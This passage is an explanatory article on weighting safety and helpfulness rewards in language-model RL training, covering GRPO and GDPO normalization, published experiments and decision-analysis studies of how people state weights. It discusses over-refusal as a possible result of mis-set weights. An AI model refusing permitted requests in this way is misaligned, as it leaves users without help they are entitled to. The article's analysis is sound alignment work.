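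For a language model, this would mean choosing example responses for both ends of the safety and helpfulness scales, then asking whether going from the bottom to the top matters more for safety or for helpfulness, and by how much. The endpoints shouldn't be too extreme. Monat gives the example of a scale for the price of a dozen eggs that runs from $0 to $10 trillion, on which all real prices get nearly the same score. If a safety score of 0 means the end of civilization, nearly every response will score close to 1, and errors in the reward model will be larger than the differences it is supposed to measure.

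### Equal weights on unequal ranges

Suppose a developer scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gives both a weight of 1. In practice, the model's safety scores vary between 0.9 and 1.0 and its helpfulness scores between 0.2 and 0.9. Safety can therefore change the reward by at most 0.1, while helpfulness can change it by up to 0.7. A response with the model's lowest safety score, 0.9, and a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 1.8. That is more than the 1.75 for a response with a perfect safety score and a helpfulness score of 0.75.

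A component's effective weight is its real influence on training, which depends on its weight and how much its score varies between responses. *MO-GRPO* (2025) proves that in GRPO, with very large groups of responses and uncorrelated scores, a component's correlation with the training signal equals its standard deviation divided by that of the whole reward. If the standard deviations are 0.03 for safety and 0.21 for helpfulness, the correlations are 0.14 and 0.99.

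The problem gets worse if the two scores conflict. The same proof covers correlated scores. If safety and helpfulness have a correlation of −0.3, safety's correlation with the training signal drops to about −0.16. Training would then favour less safe responses on average, even though both scores have the same positive weight.

*FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) reports the basic effect in a speech generator trained on several scores at once. When the researchers added the scores without first dividing each by its standard deviation, the sound-quality score, which varied more, rose faster than in a comparison run, and a score that varied less rose more slowly.

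Suppose a second developer rescales both scores so that the worst observed value is 0 and the best is 1, and again gives each a weight of 1. A gain of 0.01 on the original safety score is now worth as much as a gain of 0.07 on the original helpfulness score. Both developers can truthfully report "equal weights", though their exchange rates differ by a factor of seven. To keep the first developer's exchange rate on the new scales, the second would need weights of 0.125 for safety and 0.875 for helpfulness.

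A committee that had agreed on equal weights for the original scores would probably not reach the corrected weight by reconsidering. With an index of 0.34, the mean in the 1993 experiments, it would lower the safety weight from 0.5 to only 0.41. Safety would then count about five times as much relative to helpfulness as the committee had originally decided, and the model would likely over-refuse.

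In the apartment and gas plant problems, errors of this kind were usually harmless. The students' revised weights led to a different best option than the correct weights in only 3 of 40 cases. Such errors probably matter more in training, because the software compares huge numbers of responses instead of picking one of five options, and any change in the exchange rate can shift the model's behaviour a little.

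### When to correct a weight

Whether the first developer should change the equal weights depends on what the developer meant by "equal". Suppose a safety score of 0 stands for a seriously harmful response, and the developer decided that avoiding one matters as much as turning a useless answer into an ideal one. Then the weights are right, and safety has little influence because all the responses are fairly safe. If the developer instead meant that the gap between the safest and least safe of these responses matters as much as the gap between the most and least helpful, the weight on the original safety score should be seven times as large.

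Once the developer has decided how much helpfulness to trade for a given gain in safety, later corrections to the weight should preserve that exchange rate. The developer should reduce the weight if a new reward model has a wider spread of scores, or if someone has stretched the scores to fill a scale. But if the range shrinks because the model being trained has improved, a weight on a fixed scale should stay the same.

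Harm is the clearest case. Suppose violations fall from 10% of responses to 0.1%. Each remaining violation does as much damage as before, so its penalty should stay the same. But if the developer divides the safety score by its current standard deviation, which falls from 0.30 to about 0.03, the penalty for each violation rises more than ninefold, even though nobody decided to raise it.

The opposite error is to treat safety as finished. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each reward's weight according to how saturated that reward is, so that training concentrates on what the model hasn't yet mastered. That makes sense for formatting, but a low rate of harmful violations may depend on the penalty that the method would reduce.

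Monat discusses other decision analysts' argument that safety becomes unimportant in bridge design as all the designs exceed the safety standard by wider margins. Monat replies that safety remains vital and only small differences in safety become unimportant. A fixed scale accounts for this without any change to the weight, and it still gives a dangerous design a very low score.

*ORPG* (2026) comes close to using a fixed scale in training. The researchers calibrated the helpfulness and safety scores with statistics from held-out data, kept those statistics fixed, and gave each score a weight of 1. The penalty for a violation therefore doesn't grow just because violations have become rare.

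A developer may still have good reasons to raise the penalty. The model may become more capable, so that a violation does more damage, or rare violations may give too weak a training signal. Raising the penalty for either reason is a separate decision, which the developer can defend on its merits.

### "Safety 2.0, helpfulness 1.0"

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, recommends starting weights of 2.0 for safety, 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.5 for format, on the grounds that harmful content is a much worse failure than a mediocre answer.

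The recommendation doesn't specify the scales. In the invented example, consider a response whose safety score drops from 1.0 to 0.9, the largest drop that occurs. How much extra helpfulness would make up for it depends on what the developer does to the scores before applying the 2.0:

| Scores before weighting | Helpfulness gain that offsets the drop | Possible, with a largest gain of 0.7? |
|---|---|---|
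| Both from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | Yes |
| Safety from 0 to 100, helpfulness from 0 to 1 | 20 | No |
| Each divided by its standard deviation | 1.4 | No |

In the first case, a moderate improvement in helpfulness buys the worst safety score in the sample. In the other two, no improvement can.

The stated reason supports giving safety more weight, but not a weight of 2.0 specifically. If safety is scored on a fixed scale from harmless to catastrophic, a weight of 2.0 would mean that helping someone poison a water supply is only twice as bad as giving a useless answer. If the scale covers only trivial lapses, the same weight could be far too strict.

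Roitman's guide contains most of the remedy. It warns that a weighted sum is sensitive to scale and that raw reward-model scores can have an arbitrary scale. For GRPO, it recommends normalizing each reward within the group before applying the weights. The safety weight of 2.0 then means that one standard deviation of safety counts as much as two of helpfulness. But the size of a standard deviation still depends on the responses the model currently produces, and the damage done by a violation doesn't.

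*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) also uses a factor of 2, but with a stated scale, so another team could reproduce the factor or dispute it. The researchers measured each reward's standard deviation on about 5% of the training data, set each reward's initial weight to 1 divided by its standard deviation, and then doubled the weight on covering the right topics.

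Published ratios are hard to compare when papers don't state the scale of each score. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, which looks like the reverse of Roitman's advice. But its safety model scored answers to adversarial prompts, while its helpfulness model scored answers to a different set. Without knowing the spread of each score and how many prompts of each kind went into training, readers can't tell whether this weighting is more or less cautious than Roitman's.

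## NVIDIA's multi-reward experiments: when changing a weight changes little

Roitman recommends normalizing each reward within its group before applying the weights, a method called GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization). Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced it in *GDPO* (January 2026). They also tested changing one weight while holding the other fixed, and found that this had little effect over most of the range they tried.

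NVIDIA's experiments rewarded correctness and brevity, not safety. Software can check a length limit exactly, and exceeding it harms nobody, so applying the results to safety is an inference. However, the arithmetic of normalization is the same for any score.

### Summing first or normalizing first

GRPO adds up the weighted rewards before subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers call the result a response's advantage.

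Liu and colleagues use a small example to show what is lost when the summed rewards are normalized. Each prompt has two responses, and there are two rewards that are each 0 or 1. On one prompt, the first response earns neither reward and the second earns one, so the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. On another prompt, the first response earns neither and the second earns both, so the totals are 0 and 2. The difference has doubled, but so has the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same and the response that earns both rewards gets no stronger a signal than the one that earns a single reward.

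GDPO calculates an advantage for each reward separately, then multiplies these by the weights and adds them. For response j:

A_j = w_1·A_1j + w_2·A_2j

With both weights at 1, the first prompt still gives advantages of ±0.71, because only one reward differs between the responses. The second gives ±1.41. A last step rescales the advantages over the whole batch of prompts so that adding rewards doesn't make the updates larger. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to caption images, proves that summing rewards before normalizing them discards information about the mix of rewards behind each total, while normalizing first keeps it.

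The order of summing and normalizing rewards also determines how much a weight matters. Suppose one response is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong, with a weight of 1 on correctness and w on length. GRPO normalizes the totals, 1 and w, so for any w below 1 the correct response gets an advantage of +0.71 and the short one gets −0.71. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.1 changes neither advantage. GDPO normalizes each reward before summing, so the same change raises the correct response's advantage from 0.07 to 0.64.

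Larger groups make GRPO more responsive to the weights, but not on every prompt. If all the answers in a group are wrong, or all are right, correctness adds the same amount to every total, so the totals differ only because of length. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels w. Likewise, a safety weight in GRPO has no effect on a prompt where all the responses are equally helpful.

### Four weights on brevity

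For the main weight experiment, Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on competition mathematics, with 16 responses per problem. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and tried four weights on length. These are the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students:

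| Length weight | GRPO: correct | GRPO: over the limit | GDPO: correct | GDPO: over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Before training, the model answered 55.4% of questions correctly and exceeded the length limit 85.6% of the time. Halving the length weight did not bring back many of those long answers, although a lower weight would be expected to. Violations rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25, and they still stayed below 5%.

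The test has 30 problems and the researchers sampled 16 answers to each, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points is about one answer and means little. But accuracy under GRPO rose steadily as the length weight fell, so the weight had some effect.

According to Liu and colleagues, the model learns brevity first, almost regardless of the weight, because writing less is much easier than solving competition problems. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of the 500 training steps, while correctness dipped.

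The shape of the Pareto front may also be part of the explanation. With a weight of 0.25 on length, a short answer earns a quarter as much reward as a correct one. If the model can shorten most of its answers and lose fewer than one correct answer for every four it shortens, it will learn to shorten them at a weight of 0.25 as well as at 1.0. Qwen was a case like this in the earlier comparison of 21 models. If this explanation is right, the training worked as intended, and the developer would have to set the weight well below 0.25 to get a different model.

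A developer who changes a safety weight by 25% and sees no difference shouldn't conclude that the weight is harmless to change, because a further reduction may have an effect.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

With both weights at 1, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each earn 1 point. Liu and colleagues broke this tie by giving the length point only to correct responses. A short wrong answer then earned 0, a long correct one 1, and a short correct one 2.

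This changed the model far more than any change in the weights had. With GDPO and a length weight of 1, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and violations rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and violations from 2.1% to 29.2%. Violations probably rose because wrong answers no longer received any reward for being short, and the model gets nearly half of the AIME problems wrong. On MATH, an easier test where it gets about 94% right, violations under GDPO rose only from 0.1% to 1.4%.

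Liu and colleagues say that the weight also worked more predictably after this change. That holds for GRPO, where violations on AIME rose from 29.2% to 38.3%, 43.8% and 51.2% as the length weight fell from 1.0 to 0.25. But with GDPO, they rose from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction and then barely changed, reaching 32.8% at the lowest weight. Accuracy didn't improve as violations increased.

For safety, a developer would have to decide which reward should depend on the other. Liu and colleagues advise making the easier reward conditional on the harder one, so that the model works on the more important goal first. In their experiment, correctness was both harder and more important. Safety is usually the more important goal, but it is often the easier one, since a refusal achieves it. If the developer went by difficulty, a response would earn safety points only if it was helpful, and refusing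 to explain how to make a nerve agent would earn nothing. If the developer went by importance, a response would earn helpfulness points only if it was safe, which amounts to a safety threshold. That seems the better choice, but the mathematics results are not evidence for it, because the two rules agree in that experiment.

### What a violation costs under group normalization

*Decomposer* (2026) prefers GDPO to GRPO because GDPO stops the reward that varies most from dominating the signal. However, GRPO divides the total reward by one number, so the ratio of the weights still determines how much helpfulness offsets a point of safety, and that amount is the same for every prompt. GDPO loses this consistency because it divides each score by its own standard deviation, which depends on the other responses in the group.

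Suppose the safety score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. If a share p of the group is unsafe, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and after normalization a safe response leads an unsafe one by

gap = 1 / √(p(1 − p))

With 16 responses, this gives:

| Unsafe responses | Gap | Safety signal for an unsafe response | Safety signal for a safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
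| 4 | 2.31 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| 1 | 4.13 | −3.87 | +0.26 |
| 0 | None | – | 0 |

(The two-response example above uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. On that formula, 2.00 becomes 1.94 and 4.13 becomes 4.00.)

Suppose helpfulness runs from 0 to 1 and both weights are 1. If the helpfulness scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half the responses are unsafe, an unsafe response outscores a safe one when it is more than 0.40 points more helpful. If only one response is unsafe, that threshold rises to 0.83. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the two thresholds drop to 0.10 and 0.21. The highest of these four thresholds is about eight times the lowest even though the weights are the same, so a fixed weight does not set a fixed tradeoff between safety and helpfulness under GDPO.

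Some developers may like the larger penalty for rare violations, because it keeps those violations from disappearing from the training signal. But the penalty now varies from prompt to prompt for reasons that have little to do with harm.

If all 16 responses in a group are safe, the safety score provides no training signal. When a model gives an unsafe response to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, only about 1.6% of groups contain one. In the rest, only helpfulness affects which responses become more likely, whatever the safety weight. GRPO has this problem too. Sampling more responses per prompt would help, as would using prompts that provoke more violations, like the attacks Dai and colleagues ran against each new version of their model.

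A large penalty for safety violations doesn't rule them out either. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains AI agents for caregiving, considers GDPO with safety as one of five rewards and objects that a response with a violation can still have a positive total. By the figures above, the only unsafe response in a group of 16 loses 3.87 points for safety. If it is one standard deviation better than average on each of the other four rewards, it gains 4 points, so its total is positive and training makes it more likely.

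### A safety weight that worked

The best evidence that weights can steer safety under this kind of normalization comes from film recommendations. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeCRS*, trained language models to suggest ten films while respecting something the user wants to avoid, such as gore or animal deaths. One reward counted matches with films that people on Reddit had actually recommended, another penalized unsuitable films, and a third checked the length of the list. With Llama-3.1-8B, they tried three safety weights:

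| Safety weight | Unsuitable films among the ten | Share of matching films found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10% | 11.18% |
| 1.0 | 0.87% | 11.11% |
| 2.0 | 0.60% | 10.95% |

Quadrupling the weight reduced violations by 45% and matches by about 2%. Hao and colleagues present this as a sign that the method is robust to the choice of weight. That is a fair reading of the change in matches, but the drop in violations shows that raising the weight had its intended effect.

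The range was narrow, however. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe recommendations had already cut the violation rate from 18.9% to 1.4% before reinforcement learning began, so the weight only affected the violations that remained. The ratio of the weights is also unclear, because one appendix gives the default safety weight as 1.0, while another lists 30 for matches and 0.1 for safety.

Hao and colleagues normalize each reward over the whole batch rather than within each prompt's group. The penalty for an unsuitable film at a given place in the list therefore no longer varies from one user's prompt to another within a batch. The penalty still drifts over training as violations become rarer. Only fixed statistics, like those in *ORPG*, would prevent that.

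The multiplier λ in the safety reward, which is meant to control the size of the penalty, has no effect. Doubling λ doubles all the penalties and their standard deviation, so normalization cancels the change. A developer who wants a stronger penalty has to raise the weight applied after normalization.

### A syntax weight that backfired

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite of what they intended when they gave one part of the reward more weight. They trained two models to turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts, and scored the results from 0 to 1 on syntax (following the rules of the notation), readability and faithfulness to the description. They compared equal weights with versions that put 60% of the weight on one score.

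Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.926 on syntax with equal weights but only 0.662 with 60% of the weight on syntax, which was worse than its 0.824 before reinforcement learning. Qwen 2.5 14B showed no significant change. Putting 60% of the weight on faithfulness slightly lowered faithfulness in both models. Only the emphasis on readability in Qwen worked, raising readability from 0.923 to 0.946, while syntax fell from 0.888 to 0.812.

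Rombach and colleagues suggest that the model's candidate flowcharts were too similar in syntax for comparing them to be informative. They used groups of only four, so when one score dominates the total and barely varies, small chance differences determine the training signal.

The Llama result is dramatic but weak evidence about weights. Each setting seems to rest on a single training run, and two runs with mathematically identical rewards differed by 0.059 on syntax. Llama also collapsed, to 0.664, with equal weights when the supervised fine-tuning stage was skipped. Evidently it could collapse on this task even with equal weights, so the syntax weight may have caused the other collapse or merely failed to prevent it. Several runs per setting would help distinguish these explanations.

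### Interference between objectives

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, looked for a more general reason why a model gets worse at something it is rewarded for. They trained three small models on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using ten methods of combining the rewards, including one of their own. They counted a run as interference if one objective fell well below its peak while another improved. By this measure, 19 of 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. All but one of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method.

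Training on several rewards at once caused most of the loss in accuracy. One of the Qwen2.5 models reached 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone, but 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with equal weights. The conciseness reward favored responses shorter than the running average of earlier ones, so the target fell as responses got shorter, and they shrank from 989 tokens to 113.

Lu and Jiang derive a rule for the effect of one small training step:

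change in an objective ≈ step size × average covariance(that objective's reward, total reward)

The covariance is positive if responses that score well overall also tend to score well on that objective. For safety and helpfulness, it equals w_s·Var(s) + w_h·Cov(s, h), so safety improves only if

w_s / w_h > −Cov(s, h) / Var(s)

In the earlier invented example, the standard deviations are 0.03 for safety and 0.21 for helpfulness, and the correlation is −0.3, so the right-hand side is 0.3 × 0.21/0.03, or 2.1. Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 2 would slow the decline in safety without stopping it, and safety would improve only at weights above 2.1. Developers can compute this threshold from scores they already have.

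The rule covers only a single step, and it missed some important declines. In the mathematics runs, accuracy fell from its peak even though its covariance with the total reward was almost never negative.

Lu and Jiang's remedy raises an objective's weight during training when its covariance falls below a target. When this raised accuracy's share of the total weight from 33% to 38%, final accuracy stayed at about 35%. At a share of 74%, accuracy reached 43.5%, but conciseness fell somewhat. As in the NVIDIA experiment, only a large change in weight had a visible effect.

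On a different task, modest weight changes were enough to shift the scores. The model was rewarded for following instructions, for conciseness, and for a crude measure of helpfulness that counted words up to 150. Raising the helpfulness weight from 0.33 to 0.45 raised the helpfulness score from 0.715 to 0.954, while the instruction-following score fell from 0.693 to 0.626. Adding words is easy, which fits Liu and colleagues' explanation that the easier reward responds first.

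Lu and Jiang also ran one test with a reward for harmlessness, using prompts from the same Peking University project as Safe RLHF. Their method raised the harmlessness weight almost sevenfold, from 0.33 to 2.25, but the harmlessness score stayed at 0.999, the same as before training. The classifier that produces the score detects toxic language and doesn't check whether the model is helping with something dangerous. Nearly every response therefore already had the top score, which left almost no differences between scores for the larger weight to amplify.

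## The nuclear waste siting study: how people go wrong when asked for weights

In all these training experiments, the researchers picked the weights themselves. A developer who wants weights that reflect people's considered views about safety and helpfulness has to ask those people, and their answers depend a great deal on the question.

Asking people what matters most reveals little about the trade-offs they would accept. *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen, 1998) gives the example of a job seeker who calls salary the most important goal but wouldn't take an otherwise worse job for an extra 10 Finnish marks. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies 12 such mistakes and defines a value trade-off as how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for doing worse on another. "Safety comes first" isn't a trade-off by that definition, because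 it doesn't give an amount of safety or helpfulness.

### Four questions about the same sites

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight the attributes of possible US nuclear waste repository sites by four methods. To see how the methods differ, suppose that the sites cost between $6 billion and $10 billion and that between 10 and 40 workers would die building them (invented figures). The questions would then run roughly like this:

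| Method | Question |
|---|---|
| Ratio | Give the least important attribute 10 points. How many points does each of the others deserve, if 20 means twice as important? |
| Swing | Imagine a site with the worst value on everything. Which attribute would you move to its best value first? That change gets 100 points. How many does the next one get? |
| Trade-off | Site A costs $10 billion and 10 workers die. At site B, 40 workers die. How cheap must B be for the two to be equally good? |
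| Pricing out | How many dollars would you pay to cut the deaths from 40 to 10? |

If someone answers the trade-off question with $7 billion, that puts site B three quarters of the way along the cost range, so deaths should get three quarters of the weight of cost. That person has also valued 30 lives at $3 billion. The same person might well name a much smaller sum in answer to the pricing question, even though it measures the same quantity.

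Borcherding and colleagues first checked whether people's numbers agreed with their other answers under the same method. The trade-off method was the least consistent, while the ratio and swing methods were quite consistent and also agreed fairly well with each other. Weights from pricing out didn't correlate with those from any other method, but they came closest to the weights given by managers at the Department of Energy.

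The two methods that looked most reliable therefore did poorly on the only outside check. Borcherding and colleagues recommended the other two, with careful interactive questioning to make the trade-off answers more consistent and pricing out to keep them realistic. The managers' weights aren't the truth, and if the managers were used to thinking about safety in dollars, pricing out may have matched their weights for that reason. The result is still a good reason not to judge a method by its consistency, since someone who ignores the ranges and always writes down 100, 80 and 50 will be perfectly consistent.

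### Numbers that carry only an order

Many people do something close to that. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, ran an early Internet experiment with 407 people, mostly students. Each person named three jobs they might take and two to five attributes that mattered to them, then weighted the attributes by five methods. The average ratio between the weights of the two most important attributes varied by method (the ranges are across groups of participants):

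| Method | First weight ÷ second weight |
|---|---|
| Swing | 1.23–1.45 |
| Direct points | 1.31–1.62 |
| Trade-off | 1.36–1.56 |
| Ratio | 1.46–1.83 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, gentler scale | 2.17–2.44 |
| Analytic hierarchy process, usual scale | 3.76–3.93 |

The last two rows explain most of the problem. In the analytic hierarchy process, people choose phrases and the software turns them into numbers. "Strongly more important" counts as 5 on the usual scale and 2.33 on the gentler one. People mostly didn't pick stronger phrases on the gentler scale, as they would have if they had a ratio in mind. "Strongly more important" made up 22% of answers on one scale and 18% on the other. A developer who surveys staff with phrases like these will get weights that depend largely on the numbers the scale's designer assigned to them.

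People who give numbers directly have similar habits. With swing weighting, 62% used only multiples of ten, and almost nobody gave an attribute fewer than 10 points out of 100. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that people often use the numbers only to rank the attributes. Someone with two attributes writes 100 and 80, and someone with three writes 100, 80 and 50, so a longer list widens the gap between the highest and lowest numbers.

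People can't take this shortcut with trade-off questions, but they found the questions hard. Of 373 people, 36 gave perfectly consistent answers, and all 36 had said every attribute was equally important. Another 35 gave at least one answer implying that an attribute was worthless, for example that the highest possible salary added nothing to a job.

The choice of method often made no difference to the decision. All the methods ranked the same job first for 69% of people and produced the same complete ranking for 56%. People also rated the results of all the methods about equally, so a developer can't find the right weights by asking people whether they are happy with the outcome.

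### Splitting and equalizing

The way attributes are listed can also distort the weights. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight three objectives that were spelled out as three, four, five or six attributes. People gave significantly more total weight to an objective when the list described it in more detail. This splitting bias appeared with several methods, though somewhat less with those that infer weights from judgements of whole options. OpenAI later used a method of this kind when it fitted weights to ranked examples.

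Splitting an attribute doesn't shift everyone's weights in the same direction. Pöyhönen objected that the early studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001), Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen found that splitting an attribute could raise or lower its weight.

One explanation for the average effect is an equalizing bias, in which people start from equal weights and don't adjust them enough, so the final weights are too close together. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (2007) tested this idea on employees of an electric utility, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans to expand the power system. Each employee weighted the attributes twice, once all together and once branch by branch, and the differences between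 the two sets of weights were consistent with this explanation.

In its simplest form, with n attributes and a person who goes a fraction a of the way from equal weights to their true view,

stated weight = (1 − a)/n + a × true weight

Suppose that the members of a panel believe, on full reflection, that safety deserves twice the weight of helpfulness. One developer shows them a single safety score next to a single helpfulness score. Another splits safety into four sub-scores, for violence, self-harm, privacy and fraud, and leaves helpfulness whole. The total weight on safety compared with helpfulness comes out as follows:

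| How far the panel moves from equal weights | One safety score | Four safety sub-scores |
|---|---|---|
| All the way | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Halfway | 1.4 to 1 | 2.75 to 1 |
| Not at all | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

For a panel that moves halfway, splitting safety nearly doubles its weight relative to helpfulness. The second developer's model will refuse more, although the panel's values are the same. Splitting helpfulness into accuracy, completeness, tone and format would have the opposite effect, so the team that drafts the list of scores has a good deal of influence over the result, even if it doesn't want it.

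The usual remedy is to weight safety as a whole against helpfulness first, and then divide safety's share among its parts. This removes the pull towards 4 to 1 but not the pull towards 1 to 1. It is better to ask for the weights both ways, once with a single safety score and once with all four. In the example, the stated weight on helpfulness is 0.417 with one safety score and 0.267 with four. Under the formula, this gap of 0.15 equals (1 − a) × 0.3, so a is 0.5 and the true weight on helpfulness is one third. Real people won't move exactly the same fraction each time, but a large gap between the two answers is a clear sign that the list is affecting the weights.

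### Anchors and proxies

People answering trade-off questions can stay too close to a different starting point. In *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) had 336 people weight an apartment's rent, commute and distance to the shops. They asked, for example, how far the rent would have to fall from €1,500 to be worth as much as cutting the commute from 15 km to 5 km. People who start at €1,500 and adjust too little name too small a cut, which makes each euro look too valuable and gives rent too much weight.

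The direction of this anchoring bias depends on which attribute people use as the reference. When people compared everything with their most important attribute, that attribute got an average weight of 0.592 and the middle one got 0.272. With the least important attribute as the reference, the averages were 0.553 and 0.331, so the ratio between the top two fell from about 2.2 to 1.7.

Combining both sets of questions gave 0.581 and 0.299, which Sun and colleagues take as evidence that the combination reduces the bias. It may, but a compromise would usually fall between the two answers even if it were no more accurate, and nobody knows these people's true weights. The size of the gap between the two answers is more useful to a developer, because it shows how much the yardstick alone can change a weight.

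A proxy is a measure that stands in for what people care about, as a safety model's flag stands in for harm. Proxy bias means giving the proxy the weight that belongs to the goal. The proxy's weight should be the goal's weight multiplied by how much of the goal a unit of the proxy delivers. In the test by Pandit and colleagues, at most 286 of the cost model's 906 flags, or 32%, could have been right, going by the experts' verdicts. If people decide that a harmful answer deserves a penalty of 30 points, a flag from that model should carry a penalty of 9 or 10. Improving the cost model would be better than reducing the penalty, because the smaller penalty also applies to the flags that are right.

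### The case for equal weights

People can get weights wrong in so many ways that developers might prefer not to ask for them. Dawes (1979) argues in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that people are good at knowing which variables matter and in which direction but bad at combining them, and that the exact weights make little difference.

The evidence comes from prediction. In one study, 80 students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students from ten measures, including test scores and peer ratings. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Random weights with the correct signs reached 0.51, weights fitted to the data reached 0.57 on new cases, and equal weights reached 0.60. (The variables must first be on a common scale. Dawes calls equal weights on unstandardized scores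 "nonsensical".)

The reason is that weighted sums of the same variables tend to agree. Take two standardized scores, X and Y, with a correlation of r between them. One person gives Y double weight and another gives X double weight. The correlation between their totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

The two totals have a correlation of 0.80 even if X and Y are uncorrelated, and 0.93 if X and Y have a correlation of 0.5. So these people rank most options similarly, even though their weight ratios differ by a factor of four.

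The same formula shows that the argument fails when the attributes are negatively correlated. At r = −0.5 the correlation between the totals drops to 0.50, and at −0.8 it is zero. At −0.93 it is about −0.5, so options that one person ranks high tend to rank low for the other. Dawes limits the claim to variables that aren't negatively correlated, but McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, had already replied that most real decisions break this condition. People can easily discard an option that is worse than another on every attribute, and the options left after that form the Pareto front, where the attributes conflict.

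Both discuss a 1974 case in which the Denver police wanted bullets that were better at stopping an attacker, and opponents feared worse injuries. Officials named the attributes that mattered, and ballistics experts scored the bullets. Because the officials couldn't agree on weights, the researchers advising them used equal ones and found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and injured people less. The city council accepted it. Dawes counts this as a success for equal weights.

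But any positive weights would have discarded bullets that did worse than another on both counts. Among the rest, stopping power and low injury had a correlation of −0.98. According to McClelland, only three bullets could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. With each attribute scaled from 0 to 1, they scored (0, 1), (0.28, 0.86) and (1, 0) for stopping power and low injury. With equal weights, the middle one scores highest. Someone who gives stopping power a weight of 0.7 would value the middle bullet at 0.45 and the third at 0.70, so choosing with equal weights would lose them 35% of the value available.

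Safety and helpfulness can rise together or conflict, depending on the request. A careless answer about drug doses is less useful and less safe than a careful one, so almost any weights will favour the careful answer. When a user asks how to build a weapon, each additional correct step makes the answer more helpful to the user and more dangerous. A developer who calculates one correlation over all prompts may get a figure near zero and wrongly conclude that the weights hardly matter, even though they matter a great deal for dangerous requests. Training probably also strengthens the conflict, because the model soon stops giving answers that are both unsafe and unhelpful.

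McClelland's paper is more reassuring about small errors. If the best available options lie on a quarter circle and the true weight on one attribute is 0.25, any estimate between 0.1 and 0.4 gets at least 95% of the possible value. Reversing the weights loses 40%. In a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, equal weights lost 13% of the value, while weights based only on the rank order of the attributes lost nothing. But *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgements with random errors and found that, in some conditions, ratio judgements still led to better decisions than rankings.

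### A swing-weighting interview

The following invented interview shows how a developer might put this into practice. The respondent works on the developer's safety policy. The interviewer begins with written endpoints, because people adjust too little for a range that nobody has shown them:

| Score | Worst outcome (0) | Best outcome (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A man says he wants to follow his ex-wife, and the model explains how to hide a tracker in her car | The model declines and gives him nothing he can use |
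| Helpfulness | A woman fears that someone has hidden a tracker in her car, and the model refuses to discuss trackers | The model explains how to search the car and where to get help |

Both outcomes are realistic, and a safety model that reacts to the word "tracker" could easily confuse them. The developer leaves mass-casualty weapons off the scale because it doesn't intend to trade them against anything.

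1. The interviewer asks the respondent to imagine a model that handles both cases badly, and to choose which one to fix first. The respondent picks the stalker, which gets 100 points. Asked what fixing the other case is worth, the respondent says 50. The weights are therefore 2 to 1.

2. The interviewer turns this into a consequence: "So you would let the model help one more stalker if two more women got an answer?" The respondent says certainly not. The 50 had only meant "second".

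3. The check is a trade-off question. Model A helps one stalker and refuses no women. Model B helps no stalkers but refuses some women. How many refusals would make the two models equally bad? Counting up from zero, the respondent stops at 20. The interviewer then starts at 1,000 and counts down, and the respondent stops at 60. After looking at both answers, the respondent settles on 30, on the grounds that a woman who gets a refusal can usually find the advice elsewhere.

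4. Since Borcherding and colleagues recommend pricing out alongside trade-offs, the interviewer also asks what the company should pay for human review to prevent one case of each kind. The respondent says $3,000 for the stalker and $75 for the refusal, a ratio of 40 to 1. That's close enough to 30 to suggest that the respondent is now thinking about amounts.

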